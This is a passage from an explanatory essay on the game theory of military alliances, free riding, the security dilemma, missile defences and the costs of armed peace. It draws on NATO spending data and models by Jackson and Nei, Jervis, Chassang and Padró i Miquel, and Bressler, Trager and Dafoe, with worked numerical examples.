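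The pattern did not last. Sandler and Shimizu repeated the ranking test in *NATO Burden Sharing 1999–2010* and found almost no evidence that rich members bore a disproportionate share of the burden before 2010. By 2026, the members spending the highest shares of GDP on defence had much smaller economies than the United States. NATO estimates reported in ICDS's *Defence Spending* (2026) put Lithuania at 5.33%, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%. These four countries all border Russia, and the United States spent a little above 3%.

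The United States accounted for 60% of NATO's defence spending and 52% of its GDP in 2025, according to The Brussels Times' *Big rise in defence spending by NATO members in 2025*. But its share of the spending is falling. ICDS reports that the European members and Canada will provide 42.7% of the total in 2026, up from 30.3% in 2021.

These figures are compatible with the theory, because Olson and Zeckhauser allowed that a country bordering the enemy might value defence more than its size would suggest. They also expected free riding to decrease when members felt unusually insecure. Three members met NATO's old target of 2% of GDP in 2014, seven did in 2022, and all but three did in 2025. However, the United States was also pressing its allies to spend more, so we can't tell how much of the rise was due to fear of Russia. The theory can also explain high spending by either large countries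 or threatened ones, so it predicts little until someone measures the threat separately.

A more direct test is whether a member spends less when its allies spend more. George and Sandler (2024), in *A spatial analysis of NATO burden sharing at the operational levels*, found that NATO members did so between 1991 and 2022, with the most free riding in equipment, followed by operations and maintenance, then personnel. *A spatiotemporal analysis of NATO member states' defense spending* criticises earlier studies of this kind for ignoring how much each year's budget depends on the previous year's, so the size of the effect is still in doubt.

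### Allies who can change sides

So far the worst an ally could do was stay at home. It could also join the attack. Jackson and Nei (2015), in *Networks of Military Alliances, Wars, and International Trade*, model a world in which countries choose their allies freely and help one another only when it suits them. Any country can organise an attack with some or all of its own allies. The target can call on whichever of its allies have not joined the attackers. The attack succeeds if

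attackers' strength > γ × defenders' strength

where γ represents the offence-defence balance, with values above 1 favouring the defence. A country is vulnerable if some such attack on it would succeed. For example, if three countries of strength 20 attack a fourth that has one loyal ally, each also of strength 20, the attackers have 60 against 40 and win if γ is below 1.5.

Jackson and Nei call a network of alliances war-stable if it meets three conditions:

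- No country is vulnerable.
- No two countries could make some other country vulnerable by forming a new alliance.
- No country could drop an alliance and remain safe. (Alliances cost something to maintain, so a country would drop any that it didn't need.)

They prove that with three or more countries, no network containing any alliances can meet all three conditions. Suppose Ann and Ben lead two allied countries. Ann keeps the alliance only if she needs it, so without Ben, the leader of some third country, Cal, could gather enough partners to defeat her. Cal can't already be allied with Ben, because then he could recruit Ben against Ann, and she wouldn't be safe now. But Cal can offer Ben an alliance and a share of the spoils. If Ben accepts, Ann loses the ally she needed and Cal's side defeats her.

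A new alliance between two countries can leave a third vulnerable. Suppose five countries, numbered in order around a ring, each have a strength of 20 and are allied with their two neighbours. If γ is 2, attackers need more than twice the defenders' strength to win. Nobody is vulnerable at first, because a country and its allies have at most 60, and every target keeps at least one ally, so beating it would take more than 80. But if countries 2 and 4 form an alliance, country 4 can lead countries 2, 3 and 5 against country 1. The four attackers have a combined strength of 80, and country 1 alone can withstand only 40.

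If γ rose to 4, country 1 would be safe even then, but it would no longer need allies and would drop them. A world without alliances is war-stable only if the weakest country can hold off the two strongest together. Jackson and Nei conclude that nuclear weapons alone can't explain why many countries that lack them now live in peace among dense and lasting alliances.

The result depends heavily on the assumptions that countries drop every alliance they don't need for immediate protection, even if keeping it is almost no burden, and that an ally will attack its partner whenever it would gain from doing so. If Ben refused Cal's offer because voters objected, or to protect a reputation for keeping promises, the proof would fail.

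### How trade can hold alliances together

Jackson and Nei then add trade, which gives countries a reason to keep alliances they don't need for protection. Trading partners can also fight together, so each country ends up with spare allies. Allies will still attack another ally if they would all profit, but they now have to weigh the trade they would lose against what they would gain.

Suppose all countries are equally strong, trade leads each to keep ten partners, and no two countries have more than two partners in common. In the worst case, one of the target's own partners leads the attack, brings its nine other partners, and recruits one more country. There are then 11 attackers and seven defenders, including the target. No attack can succeed if γ is at least 11/7, or about 1.57.

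Trade can also make conquest unprofitable. If conquering a country brings 20 in spoils, at least two attackers have to share them, so some attacker gets no more than 10. If losing a trading partner costs at least 10, a country's partners won't attack it. Only outsiders then threaten it, and ten partners are enough protection if γ is at least 11/9, or about 1.22. This works even if the countries form separate blocs whose members are all allied with one another, where a member's partners could otherwise join together to attack it. In both cases the defence still needs some advantage.

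Wars between states did become rarer as trade grew. From 1820 to 1949 there were 0.00059 wars a year for each pair of countries, and from 1950 to 2000 there were 0.00006. Alliances became denser and longer-lasting too:

| | Before 1950 | After 1950 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average number of alliances per country | 2.5 | 10.5 |
| Chance that an alliance still exists five years later | 70% | 95% |

The fall in wars per pair of countries exaggerates the decline in war, because the number of countries rose from 75 in 1950 to 192 in 2003, which added many pairs of small, distant states that could hardly fight each other. Wars per country fell less, from 0.012 a year in 1820–1959 to 0.004 a year in 1960–2000.

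Trade also only partly matches the timing of the decline in war. World exports were 11.9% of output in 1913 and 11.7% in 1973. Jackson and Nei say that trade before 1914 was not yet extensive enough to prevent war, but wars were far less frequent in 1973, when exports were a similar share of output. They acknowledge that nuclear weapons, rising incomes and the spread of democracy could also explain the decline.

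Jackson and Nei's comparison of individual countries gives some support to the theory. Between 1950 and 2000, neighbours that traded more with each other were less likely to be at war. Part of this link must exist because war cuts trade. When they count only the first year of each war, the estimated effect falls by two-thirds, and it is no longer statistically significant once they account for repeated observations of the same pair. Countries that traded more with their allies were also at war less often, but this result also loses significance when they compare each country only with itself over time.

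### When the winners divide the prize

*The alliance formation puzzle and capacity constraints* (Konrad and Kovenock, 2009) describes two problems that make alliances less attractive. Members are tempted to leave the effort to one another, and if they win, they may fight over how to divide what they won. It is therefore puzzling that so many alliances exist.

Suppose three rivals compete for a prize of 100 in a ratio contest with r = 1 and no fixed cost. If each fights alone, each spends 22.2 and nets 11.1 on average. If two of them join forces, they know that winning means fighting each other for the prize. In that second fight each ally would spend 25 and net 25 on average, so beating the third rival is worth only 25 to each. The third rival still stands to win the full 100, so it spends 16, while the allies spend 4 in total. The allies win one time in five and net 3 each on average.

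Even a binding agreement to split the prize equally would only bring the allies back to 11.1. It would end their losses from fighting each other, but each would still leave some of the work to its partner.

Konrad and Kovenock show that limits on the members' budgets can make an alliance worthwhile, if the budgets are neither very large nor very small. In *Endogenous Alliances in Survival Contests* (Konishi and Pan, 2021), alliances form when the members' efforts are moderately complementary, as those of an army and a navy might be. No useful alliance forms if one member's effort can replace another's. Niou and Zeigler, in *External Threat, Internal Rivalry, and Alliance Formation*, find that allies who fear each other commit more to the common fight and free ride less, which improves their chance of winning. The weaker ally then has to commit a larger proportion of its resources than the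 stronger one, the opposite of what happened to Little Atlantis.

The puzzle matters less for a purely defensive coalition than for attackers, who have to agree on how to divide what they take. Each member of a defensive coalition keeps its own territory, so there may be nothing new to divide.

### Attackers that combine

A coalition that can deter any single attacker may fail to deter two. In the opening example, the four members have 80 units between them. If two attackers strike different members at once and the coalition sends 40 units to defend each member, each attacker can gain about 9.5. The coalition would need 128 units to deter both attacks. But an attacker that expected the other to join and ended up attacking alone would face all 80 units and lose, so each will hold back unless it trusts the other to attack on time.

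Attackers may also join forces against one target. Suppose one attacker wants the target's port, worth 100, and another wants its mines, worth 60. If they act separately, deterring the first takes a defence of 64 and deterring the second takes 33. If they share a single fixed cost and choose their total effort jointly, the prize is worth 160 to them and deterring them takes 113, more than 64 and 33 combined.

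But attackers can also free ride. If each chooses its own effort, the one that wants the port does all the fighting, like Big Atlantis, while the other waits for its mines. If that attacker also has to bear the fixed cost, a defence of 64 is still enough to deter them.

Countries that attack together seem to be more closely allied with each other than countries that defend together. Jackson and Nei examined 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 in which at least one side had three or more countries. Among the attackers, 61% of pairs were allied, compared with 33% among the defenders. This may be because attackers can choose their partners before the war, while a defending side often grows as the war spreads.

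### Offers that split the defenders

An attacker can also try to deal with the defenders one at a time, but it has to convince the others that its quarrel is only with the first. Che, Huang and Lim (2026), in *First They Came for the Others*, model an attacker facing two countries. Everyone knows which country the attacker values more, but only the attacker knows how much it values either. It attacks the more valuable one first. That country decides whether to fight, and the second country sees that decision before choosing whether to help. If the second country knew it would be attacked next, it would always help.

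In one of their examples, scaled up here for readability, a country loses 100 if it is conquered and 40 if it fights. The attacker beats one country 80% of the time and both together 20%. A country therefore loses 120 on average if it fights alone, 100 if it surrenders, and 60 if the two fight together. The second country joins only if it thinks it has at least a 60% chance of being attacked next.

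If each country's value to the attacker is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100, the formulas give the results below. The second column shows the probability that the attacker, expecting the first country to surrender, also wants the second.

| Cost of attacking one country | Chance that the second is next | Second country's choice | Chance of an attack |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 82% | join | 50% |
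| 15 | 74% | join | 13% |
| 22 | 64% | join | 0% |
| 30 | 54% | stay out | 91% |
| 60 | 25% | stay out | 64% |

Raising the cost of attack deters more attackers until the cost reaches 25, where the coalition breaks down. When attacking is very costly, an attacker that still attacks probably has some special reason to want the first country. The second country concludes that it is probably safe and stays out. The first would then have to fight alone, so it surrenders, and many attackers that feared a joint defence now find it worthwhile to attack. A higher cost of attack always helps a single defender, but it can hurt a coalition whose members are free to stay out.

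The size of the jump depends on what the countries expect of each other. At costs above 25, joint resistance is also stable and would deter every attack if everyone expected it. Che and colleagues assume that the countries settle on the outcome best for the attacker, but they find the same jump at 25 if the countries instead resist only some of the time.

The attacker can encourage the second country to stay out by describing its demands as limited. In 1938, Hitler presented his claim to the Sudetenland as a grievance about ethnic Germans in Czechoslovakia. A neutrality treaty with the second country may work even better. Suppose an attack costs 22, so joint resistance would deter it. The attacker and the second country then sign a treaty that costs either of them 5 to break. The second country now puts its chance of being next at 56% instead of 64%, and joining the fight would cost it 65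 instead of 60, so it stays out. The chance of an attack rises from zero to 95% for the first country and from zero to 53% for the second.

A country that foresaw all this would not sign the treaty. Che and colleagues study what a treaty does once it exists, and do not explain why a country would sign one. They compare this to the German–Soviet pact of 1939, which made it easier to see Germany's attack on Poland as a limited conflict. Germany invaded the Soviet Union less than two years later.

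The second country may also stay out if a third country will probably defend it later, because waiting is then safer. The first victim may then have to face the attacker alone. Che and colleagues suggest that Russia may have expected Ukraine's neighbours in NATO to stay out for this reason, although many Western states did support Ukraine.

A defence treaty between the two threatened countries has the opposite effect, because it penalises even a member that feels safe for staying out. When an attack costs 30, a penalty of just over 6 for breaking the promise is enough to bring the second country into the fight, and then no attack is worthwhile. When an attack costs 60, the second country feels much safer, so the penalty has to be above 35.

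## When one side's defences make peace less secure

Most defences can also help a country that starts a war. A navy that keeps a country's shipping lanes open can also blockade its rival's ports, and a missile shield protects its owner even in a war that the owner started. Defences like these create a security dilemma because they make other states less safe, whatever their owner intends. An exception is a treaty that brings allies into a war only when someone attacks a member, which poses no danger to a neighbour that stays at peace.

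*Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) gives the standard account of how one state's defences can make another less secure. Bars on a house's windows alarm only burglars, but states rarely have such harmless ways to protect themselves. Before the First World War, Britain needed a large navy to protect its trade, but that navy could also seize German colonies and merchant ships. When Germany built its own fleet, Britain feared that the German army could then cross the sea.

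### The two conditions

Jervis argues that two conditions determine how severe the security dilemma is. One is the offence-defence balance. When defence has the advantage, a state can restore its safety by adding less to its forces than its rival has added, so an arms race soon dies down. When attack has the advantage, each side has to add more than the other, and in a crisis both may do better to strike than to wait. In 1914, European leaders believed that whoever moved first could disrupt the other side's mobilisation, but the war showed that trenches and machine guns favoured the defender. Jervis argues that if the leaders had known this, they would have rushed to their own trenches instead of into enemy territory.

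The other condition is whether states can tell defensive arms from offensive ones. If they can, a peaceful state can show that it is peaceful by buying only defensive arms, and its neighbours get some warning when another state starts buying offensive ones. Jervis calls a weapon purely defensive if it can keep an enemy out but can't enter the enemy's land, such as a fort or a fixed gun. Many weapons are harder to classify. Salvador de Madariaga, a Spanish statesman who took part in disarmament talks between the world wars, thought that whether a weapon was offensive or defensive depended on "which end of it you are looking at".

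The two conditions give four possible situations:

| | Attack has the advantage | Defence has the advantage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| States can't tell the arms apart | Most dangerous. Europe before 1914 came close, because leaders believed attack had the advantage. | The dilemma remains, but peaceful states can often all be fairly safe. Most of history fits here. |
| States can tell the arms apart | No dilemma, but aggression may succeed. Peaceful states get some warning. | Safest. Europe could have been here before 1914 if its leaders had understood their weapons. |

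Jervis holds that states tend to assume the worst when they can't judge a rival's motives from its weapons. Glaser (1997), in *The Security Dilemma Revisited*, calls this a mistake in reasoning. If peaceful and greedy states would buy the same weapons, a rival learns nothing about motives from the purchase and has no reason to become more suspicious. But the purchase can still make war more likely if it changes what each side would gain by attacking.

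### A shield against retaliation

In 2002, the United States began to deploy a missile defence system, abandoning a 1972 treaty that restricted such systems. The American government said the system would only reduce the damage from an incoming strike and so could not threaten stability. Russia and China called it destabilising. *Defensive Weapons and Defensive Alliances* (Chassang and Padró i Miquel, 2008) uses a repeated game to examine who was right.

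In each period, two equal countries choose simultaneously whether to attack. A period of peace is worth π to each. A country that attacks a peaceful neighbour gets f in that period, while the neighbour gets s. If both attack, each gets w. Striking first is better than fighting on equal terms, which is better than suffering a surprise attack, so f > w > s. After any attack, the countries fight in every later period and each get w per period.

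The discount factor, δ, is how much a payoff in the next period counts compared with the same payoff now. Peace can last if each country values it more than a surprise attack followed by permanent war:

π/(1 − δ) > f + δw/(1 − δ)

The predatory incentive is the amount by which the right side exceeds the left. Suppose δ is 0.8, a period of peace is worth 5, a first strike 12 and a period of war 2. Permanent peace is then worth 25, while an attack is worth 20 (12 at once and 8 from the war that follows), so neither country attacks.

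Now one country builds a shield that raises its payoff from each period of war to 3.5. Its first strike still brings 12, but the war that follows is now worth 14. Attacking is therefore worth 26, and peace fails because the shield has weakened the retaliation that deterred the attack. Any shield that raises the payoff from each period of war above 3.25 would have the same effect.

The shield also makes the other country's first strike less profitable, but peace still fails because the shield's owner now wants to attack. If the other country builds the same shield, both countries' first strikes become less profitable. Peace is possible again if the shield lowers the value of a first strike by more than 1, and as secure as it was originally if the shield lowers it by 6, though both countries then have to pay for their shields.

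Giacomello and Lambertini (2016), in *Defensive Weapons and Star Wars*, object to the idea of a permanent nuclear war because the first exchange might destroy both countries. They instead model a single round of severe punishment, after which peace can resume. In this model, equal shields don't affect whether peace can last, but unequal shields still make it less secure. When a country gains as much from making an attack as it would lose from suffering an equal one, both countries need a discount factor of at least 0.25 to stay at peace. If only one country has a shield, and it stops 30% of an attack, that country's minimum rises to 0.51 and the other's falls to 0.12. If the shield stops half, its owner will not stay at peace at any discount factor below 1.

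### When fear is a reason to attack

So far, neither country has had reason to fear a surprise attack during peace, because each can predict exactly what the other will do. Chassang and Padró i Miquel then suppose that the value of peace varies and that each country observes it with its own small error. Each country must now consider what its rival may have observed, and what the rival may think that country observed. Even if the errors are tiny, a country might attack because it expects to be attacked. Its gain from attacking in that case, w − s, is its preemptive incentive.

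Suppose the victim of a surprise attack gets −4 in the first period. Without a shield, a country that keeps the peace rather than attacking gains 5 if its rival is peaceful (25 against 20) and loses 6 if its rival attacks (−4 against 2). It should attack if it puts the chance of being attacked above 5/11, or 45%, which is its tipping point. Peace survives the small errors only if the two countries' tipping points add up to more than 100%. Here they add up to 91%, so peace fails, even though both countries would prefer it to any attack.

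Chassang and Padró i Miquel state the same condition using products. The product of the two countries' losses from attacking a peaceful rival must exceed the product of their preemptive incentives. The condition fails here because 5 × 5 is less than 6 × 6.

A modest shield can now preserve peace. Suppose it raises its owner's war payoff only from 2 to 2.5, but improves the owner's payoff from suffering a surprise attack from −4 to 0 and cuts the value of the rival's first strike from 12 to 9. The owner is more tempted to attack a peaceful rival, but it has much less to fear from a surprise attack, so its tipping point rises to 55%. The rival's rises to 57% because its first strike is worth less. The two tipping points add up to 112%, and peace survives. The larger shield would still destroy peace, because its owner would gain by attacking even if it were certain that the rival would stay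 peaceful.

The benefit disappears if the countries are patient enough. The next table gives the smallest value per period at which peace survives the small errors:

| Discount factor | Neither has a shield | One has the modest shield |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.80 | 5.20 | 4.82 |
| 0.90 | 3.60 | 3.61 |
| 0.95 | 2.80 | 3.03 |

The shield reduces the danger of a surprise attack only in the first period of a war, but it makes every later period more bearable for an owner that attacks. The more the future counts, the more the second effect outweighs the first. At a discount factor of 0.95, no shield with these effects on war and on the rival's first strike would make peace more secure, unless suffering a surprise attack became better than fighting on equal terms.

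Chassang and Padró i Miquel conclude that this greatly weakens the case for calling defensive weapons stabilising. But the table also shows that patient countries can keep the peace even when each period of it is worth much less to them. At a discount factor of 0.95, even the larger shield would not break a peace worth 5 a period, because peace would be worth 100 in total and attacking 78.5. As the discount factor approaches 1, a shield breaks the peace only if its owner would rather have permanent war than permanent peace. So a shield makes peace between very patient countries less secure, but peace may still be worth much more to them than attacking.

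### Help that goes only to the victim

Unlike the shield, an ally can stay out of a war that its partner started. Chassang and Padró i Miquel consider a third country that fights for its partner only when the partner suffers a surprise attack. The third country's help makes such an attack less harmful to the partner and less profitable for the attacker, without helping the partner launch an attack of its own.

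In the example without a shield, suppose the ally's help adds 0.5 to the victim's payoff in every period after the first and subtracts 0.5 from the attacker's. The rival's attack is then worth 18 instead of 20, and the partner's preemptive incentive falls from 6 to 4. The tipping points rise to 54% for the rival and 56% for the partner, which is enough to preserve peace. Chassang and Padró i Miquel prove that such an alliance always makes peace easier to sustain when each country is slightly unsure what the other has seen. Without that uncertainty, the alliance makes no difference, because the partner is as tempted to attack as before.

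The result depends on outsiders being able to see who struck first. If they can't, the ally may end up helping an aggressor, and the alliance works like a shield. An ally willing to join an attack, as in Jackson and Nei's networks, could do even more harm. Chassang and Padró i Miquel see a possible problem here for NATO enlargement and American relations with Taiwan. In 1979 the United States replaced its mutual defence treaty with Taiwan by a law that deliberately contains no promise of collective defence.

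Peacekeepers who end a war regardless of who began it can also encourage attacks. In *Conflict and Deterrence under Strategic Risk*, a longer study with the same basic game, Chassang and Padro i Miquel (2008) find that, when there is no uncertainty, any intervention that comes too late to prevent the first strike makes peace harder to sustain. If peacekeepers in the example impose a settlement worth 4 a period after the first period of war, an attack is worth 28 and peace fails.

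When countries fear a surprise attack, late intervention can still help if such an attack would leave its victim at a lasting disadvantage. But if the victim could soon fight back on equal terms, a promise to intervene late mostly protects the aggressor.

### Larger arsenals and costlier wars

The same study examines what happens when both countries acquire more weapons. If each can predict the other's behaviour, larger equal arsenals always help to keep the peace, because they make war worse for the attacker too. If each fears a surprise attack, more weapons may do the opposite by making it much worse to be the victim. Peace must then be worth more than the value of attacking first plus the preemptive incentive. These illustrative numbers, which count all present and future payoffs, show how the effect can change direction:

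| Arsenals | Attack first | Both attack | Suffer a surprise attack | Peace must exceed, without fear | Peace must exceed, with fear |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small | 20 | 10 | 4 | 20 | 26 |
| Medium | 18 | 9 | −1 | 18 | 28 |
| Very large | −40 | −41 | −42 | −40 | −39 |

Medium-sized arsenals make attacking first worse, but being caught unprepared worse still. With very large arsenals, war is about equally disastrous however it starts, so neither greed nor fear is a good reason to attack. Chassang and Padró i Miquel suggest that this could explain why nuclear weapons helped prevent direct war between the superpowers while semi-automatic weapons fuelled civil wars in Africa. They built the model to reconcile those two observations, so the observations can't also serve as a test of it.

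Unequal strength can also help keep the peace. Suppose two countries would fight over a prize of 100, and war would do 20 of damage to each. A surprise attack doubles the attacker's effective strength and halves the victim's. Between equals, attacking first is worth 60, fighting on equal terms is worth 30 and being caught by surprise is worth nothing, so peace must be worth more than 90. If one country is overwhelmingly stronger, it wins however the war begins, so neither gains from surprise. Peace then only has to be worth more than 80, which is what the stronger country would get by attacking. A peace worth 85 would therefore survive between these unequal countries but not between equals. The weaker country must still be able to do the 20 of damage, because conquering it would be worth the full 100 if it disarmed completely.

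Baliga and Sjöström (2019), in *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict*, find that war can be more likely when it would do more harm, even though the countries in their model bargain over territory and don't launch surprise attacks. Two countries each hold half of a disputed area. Each can claim more, without knowing how politically damaging it would be for the other to make a claim. If both make claims, they fight. If only one does, the other can concede or fight. The more a war would harm a country, the more it will concede to avoid one, and the more its rival stands to gain by making a claim.

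To see the size of the effect, suppose a share x of the territory is worth 100√x to either country, so that losing land hurts more than gaining the same amount helps. A country that makes the only claim would win a resulting war 60% of the time. The political price of a claim is equally likely to be anything from −20 to 80, where a negative price means that the claim is popular at home. The formulas then give:

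| Cost of war to each country | Share that a lone claimant gets | Chance of war |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 91% | 15.2% |
| 20 | 96% | 16.2% |
| 40 | 100% | 17.1% |
| 50 | 100% | 14.5% |
| 60 | 100% | 12.5% |

As the cost of war rises to 40, making a claim becomes more rewarding. Beyond that, a country that faces a claim without making one already gives up everything, so a higher cost only makes countries more afraid that both will make claims. The increase in war is small here, but it shows that a higher cost of war does not always make war rarer.

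This result concerns a cost that rises for both sides. Baliga and Sjöström also consider defences that reduce only their owner's cost of war, such as walls or missile defences. These usually make the rival less likely to claim territory, because the owner will concede less. They have the opposite effect when the owner would still give up everything to avoid a war and the rival makes claims mainly out of fear. The defences then make the owner more willing to make its own claims but no more willing to resist the rival's, so the rival becomes more aggressive.

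### Whether denial alone has the same problem

In the repeated game, a shield does harm only because it helps its owner in a war the owner started. Suppose the modest shield still blunts a surprise attack but leaves the owner's war payoff at 2. The owner is no more tempted to attack than before, the rival is less tempted, and the owner has less to fear. Such a shield does no harm when fear doesn't matter, and when fear does matter, it makes peace easier to sustain, however patient the countries are.

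Most real defences, however, are of some use to an aggressor. A fort can protect an aggressor from retaliation by keeping out the other side's army. Jervis cites a report that Germany's foreign minister said in 1936 that the countries of central Europe would change their policies once German fortifications kept France out. France could then do less to help them. Some defences also assist the attack itself. Egypt could not have attacked Israel in 1973 without air defences that covered the battlefield. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model understates the danger from defences that can advance with an army, because the shield in their model doesn't change its owner's gain from a first strike.

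The danger also depends on how the neighbour protects itself. Suppose the neighbour's defences reduce the value of a first strike from 12 to 4. Even with the larger shield, attacking is then worth only 18, against 25 for peace. The shield has weakened the neighbour's retaliation, but the neighbour no longer needs retaliation to be safe. Two countries that rely on denial can therefore strengthen their defences with much less risk to peace than two that rely on punishment.

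Nuclear rivals are usually in the second position, because neither can stop the other's missiles. Jervis points out that this reverses the ordinary meaning of defence. Missiles that can only destroy cities in retaliation help preserve peace, while a system that protects cities could free its owner to attack. Some supporters of arms control therefore opposed missile defences around cities but favoured them around missile bases, where they protected the ability to retaliate.

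*Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) discusses "active shields", weapons that can fire only in response to aggression, as a way for the United States to show rivals that it could not use certain systems for a first strike. Rivals would have to be confident that the weapons had this limit. Even then, the limit might not be enough, because an interceptor that can only shoot down incoming missiles can still protect an owner that started a war with other weapons. To be as safe for others as the alliance that helps only victims, the interceptor would have to stop a first strike but let retaliation through.

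A shield may also cause a war before it is finished. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) warns that a leading military power might strike first if it expected others to develop effective missile defences. Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model leaves out such preventive attacks because each country either has a shield from the start or never gets one. In the example, suppose the larger shield will be ready next period and its owner will then attack. If the other country waits, it gets 5 now and, at best, a war on equal terms from then on, for a total of 13, whereas it gets 20 if it strikes now. If both countries were instead due to finish equal shields at the same time, and those shields took 6 off the value of a first strike, it would have no such reason to strike, because peace would still be worth 25 to each and an attack only 20.

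## What it costs to keep two armed rivals at peace

When two states can attack each other, each often relies on a single army for both defence and conquest. Each needs enough arms to make an attack on it unprofitable, and must pay for them as long as the rivalry lasts. This spending is a cost of peace, and it can grow until a state would rather fight than keep paying.

### The least arms that keep the peace

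*Cooperation, Conflict, and the Costs of Anarchy* (Fearon 2018) models two states that choose in each period how much to arm and whether to attack. Arms also influence how the states settle other disputes, so each is tempted to buy more than its safety requires. They can agree to limit their arms, but only down to a level set by the "war constraint". Below that level, a state would gain by attacking.

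*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, by Bressler, Trager and Dafoe, extends this model. It begins with a single decision between two identical states whose arms are already fixed. Each state has resources of 100 per period and spends *a* on arms. The states also dispute issues worth *G* per period, which they share equally while at peace. If they fight, the loser gets nothing from then on. The winner takes all the disputed issues, gains territory worth *T* per period and no longer needs arms, but loses *D* per period to war damage. The discount factor is *δ*.

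Permanent peace is worth

(100 − a + G/2)/(1 − δ)

to each state. A state that attacks and wins with probability p expects

100 − a + pW, where W = (G − D + δ(100 + T))/(1 − δ)

W is the value of victory, and θ is the offence-defence balance. With equal arms, an attacker wins with probability θ/(θ + 1), so attack has the advantage when θ is above 1.

Whether the states fight depends on this balance and on whether it pays to attack a peaceful rival:

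| | Attacking a peaceful rival does not pay | Attacking a peaceful rival pays |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Defence has the advantage | Peace | One state attacks, though each would rather be the defender |
| Attack has the advantage | Peace, or war if each expects the other to attack | Both attack |

For example, let G be 20, T 80, D 10 and δ 0.5, so that a period stands for several years. Victory is then worth 200. If each state spends 10 on arms, peace is also worth 200, and a state gains by attacking a peaceful rival only if θ is above 1.22. Raising each state's spending to 30 lowers the value of peace to 160 and the threshold for θ to 0.82.

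With the heavier spending, war can therefore break out even when defence has the advantage. Bressler and colleagues call this case "rope-a-dope", after Muhammad Ali's boxing tactic of letting an opponent tire himself out. They compare it to Germany's plan for the Battle of Verdun in 1916 to provoke the French into attacking strong German positions.

When the states can choose their arms, an attacker can also arm specially for the attack. Its chance of winning follows the ratio contest with r = 1, so the war constraint becomes

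(100 − a + G/2)/(1 − δ) ≥ 100 + (√W − √(a/θ))²

provided the attacker can afford its best effort. The smallest a that satisfies this is the price of deterrence for each state.

A state's arms make attacking it less profitable, but paying for them makes peace less attractive to that state. In the example with θ at 0.5, 5.1 units each would be enough to deter attack if arms were free. Having to pay for those units makes each state more willing to attack, so the other needs more arms, which makes peace less attractive still. The process settles at 7.6 units each. Fearon identifies this feedback as a source of waste that arises even when each state is sure of the other's aims.

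Each state needs more arms to keep the peace when conquest is more valuable or war does less damage. Raising T from 80 to 100 increases the arms each needs from 7.6 units to 13.4, while doubling D to 20 instead lowers them to 4.0. Trade can also reduce the arms needed. *Trade Interdependence, Arming and the Choice between War and Peace* (Garfinkel and Syropoulos, 2025) studies rivals that lose the gains from trade if they fight. If trade adds 5 per period to each state's income in the example, each needs only 5.1 units of arms.

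If war does enough damage, the states need no arms. When the damage D is greater than G/2 + δT, which is 50 in the example, attacking is not worthwhile even against an unarmed rival. Bressler and colleagues call this the Pyrrhic victory condition and suggest that nuclear weapons may have created this condition for many countries today.

### Why the middle can be the worst place

As attack gains the advantage, each state needs more arms to keep the peace. In the example, peace fails once θ is above 0.75. Each state then arms for the war it expects:

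| Offence-defence balance, θ | Outcome | Each state's arms | Average value to each state |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | peace | 1.1 | 217.8 |
| 0.5 | peace | 7.6 | 204.7 |
| 0.75 | peace | 24.0 | 172.0 |
| 1 | war | 50.0 | 150.0 |
| 3 | war | 37.5 | 162.5 |
| 10 | war | 16.5 | 183.5 |

An unarmed peace would be worth 220 to each state. They come closest to this when defence has a large advantage, and do worst when neither attack nor defence has one. When attack has a large advantage, who attacks matters more than who has the larger army, so the states spend less on arms. Bressler and colleagues conclude that states' welfare is U-shaped, falling and then rising as the advantage shifts from defence to attack.

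Wars also tend to be shorter when attack has the advantage. In a later version of the model, a war is a series of operations, each of which ends in stalemate with probability 1/(θ + 1). A war therefore takes 1 + 1/θ operations on average, which is 11 at θ = 0.1, 2 at θ = 1 and 1.1 at θ = 10. If each operation costs the same, war costs much less when attack has a large advantage.

In 1806 Napoleon invaded Prussia with 160,000 men who could live off the land, and took Berlin in 19 days. Russia was poorer and larger, so before invading it in 1812 he assembled 685,000 men and a huge supply network, but he still lost most of the men.

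In the model, a technology favouring attack could leave states better off if it replaced an expensive peace with a quick war that united them. In the table, the war at θ = 10 is worth more on average than the peace at θ = 0.75. Bressler and colleagues suggest that this happened in Japan in the late sixteenth century and in China in the third century BC, when better armies and siege weapons helped a few rulers conquer their rivals and end long periods of war.

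But at θ = 10, the winner gets 283.5 and the loser 83.5, a large difference that the average doesn't show. A state with logarithmic utility would value that gamble the same as a certain 154, so it would prefer the armed peace, which gives it 172. The average also measures what states gain, and largely leaves out the people who would die in the war.

Japan's unification did not immediately bring peace either. Toyotomi Hideyoshi completed it in 1590 with a very large army that then had nothing to do, and he invaded Korea two years later. The war killed at least hundreds of thousands of people. Defeating every domestic rival removes the need for arms only if there are no other states to fear or conquer.

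Bressler and colleagues also caution that states do best when defence has a strong advantage, and that leaders have often overestimated the power of attack. North Korea in 1950 and Iraq in 1980 both invaded expecting a quick victory but ended up in long wars. A peaceful federation would bring the same savings as conquest without the war. Their model leaves out accidental nuclear war, the harm a war does to other countries and the danger that a bad government will rule the united territory. It also treats the balance between offence and defence as fixed, although armies often find ways to overcome whichever of the two has the advantage.

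### Fighting once to avoid arming forever

Two rational states can usually find a settlement that both prefer to war, but perhaps not if peace is expensive enough. The political scientist Robert Powell showed in *Guns, Butter, and Anarchy* (1993) that states may fight because the arms they need to deter each other would cost too much.

In *Economic Origins of War and Peace*, Coe (2012) develops this into a general explanation he calls costly peace. Suppose two equal rivals have a joint income of 100 a year, and a war would permanently destroy 20 of it. The winner would have the remaining 80, so war is worth 40 a year to each on average. If deterrence costs them a combined 10 a year, they have 90 left and can each take 45. If it costs 30, they have only 70 left, and no division can give both of them 40.

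This war can happen without a shift in power or private information about the other side. Either state can deter an attack this year at a reasonable price, but it has to pay again every year, while victory would end the payments. Paying 10 a year forever costs the equivalent of 100 now if δ is 0.9, and 500 if δ is 0.98. A more patient state may therefore be more willing to fight, because one decisive war ends the need for arms. In Chassang and Padró i Miquel's model, by contrast, patience helped to preserve peace because a war never ended.

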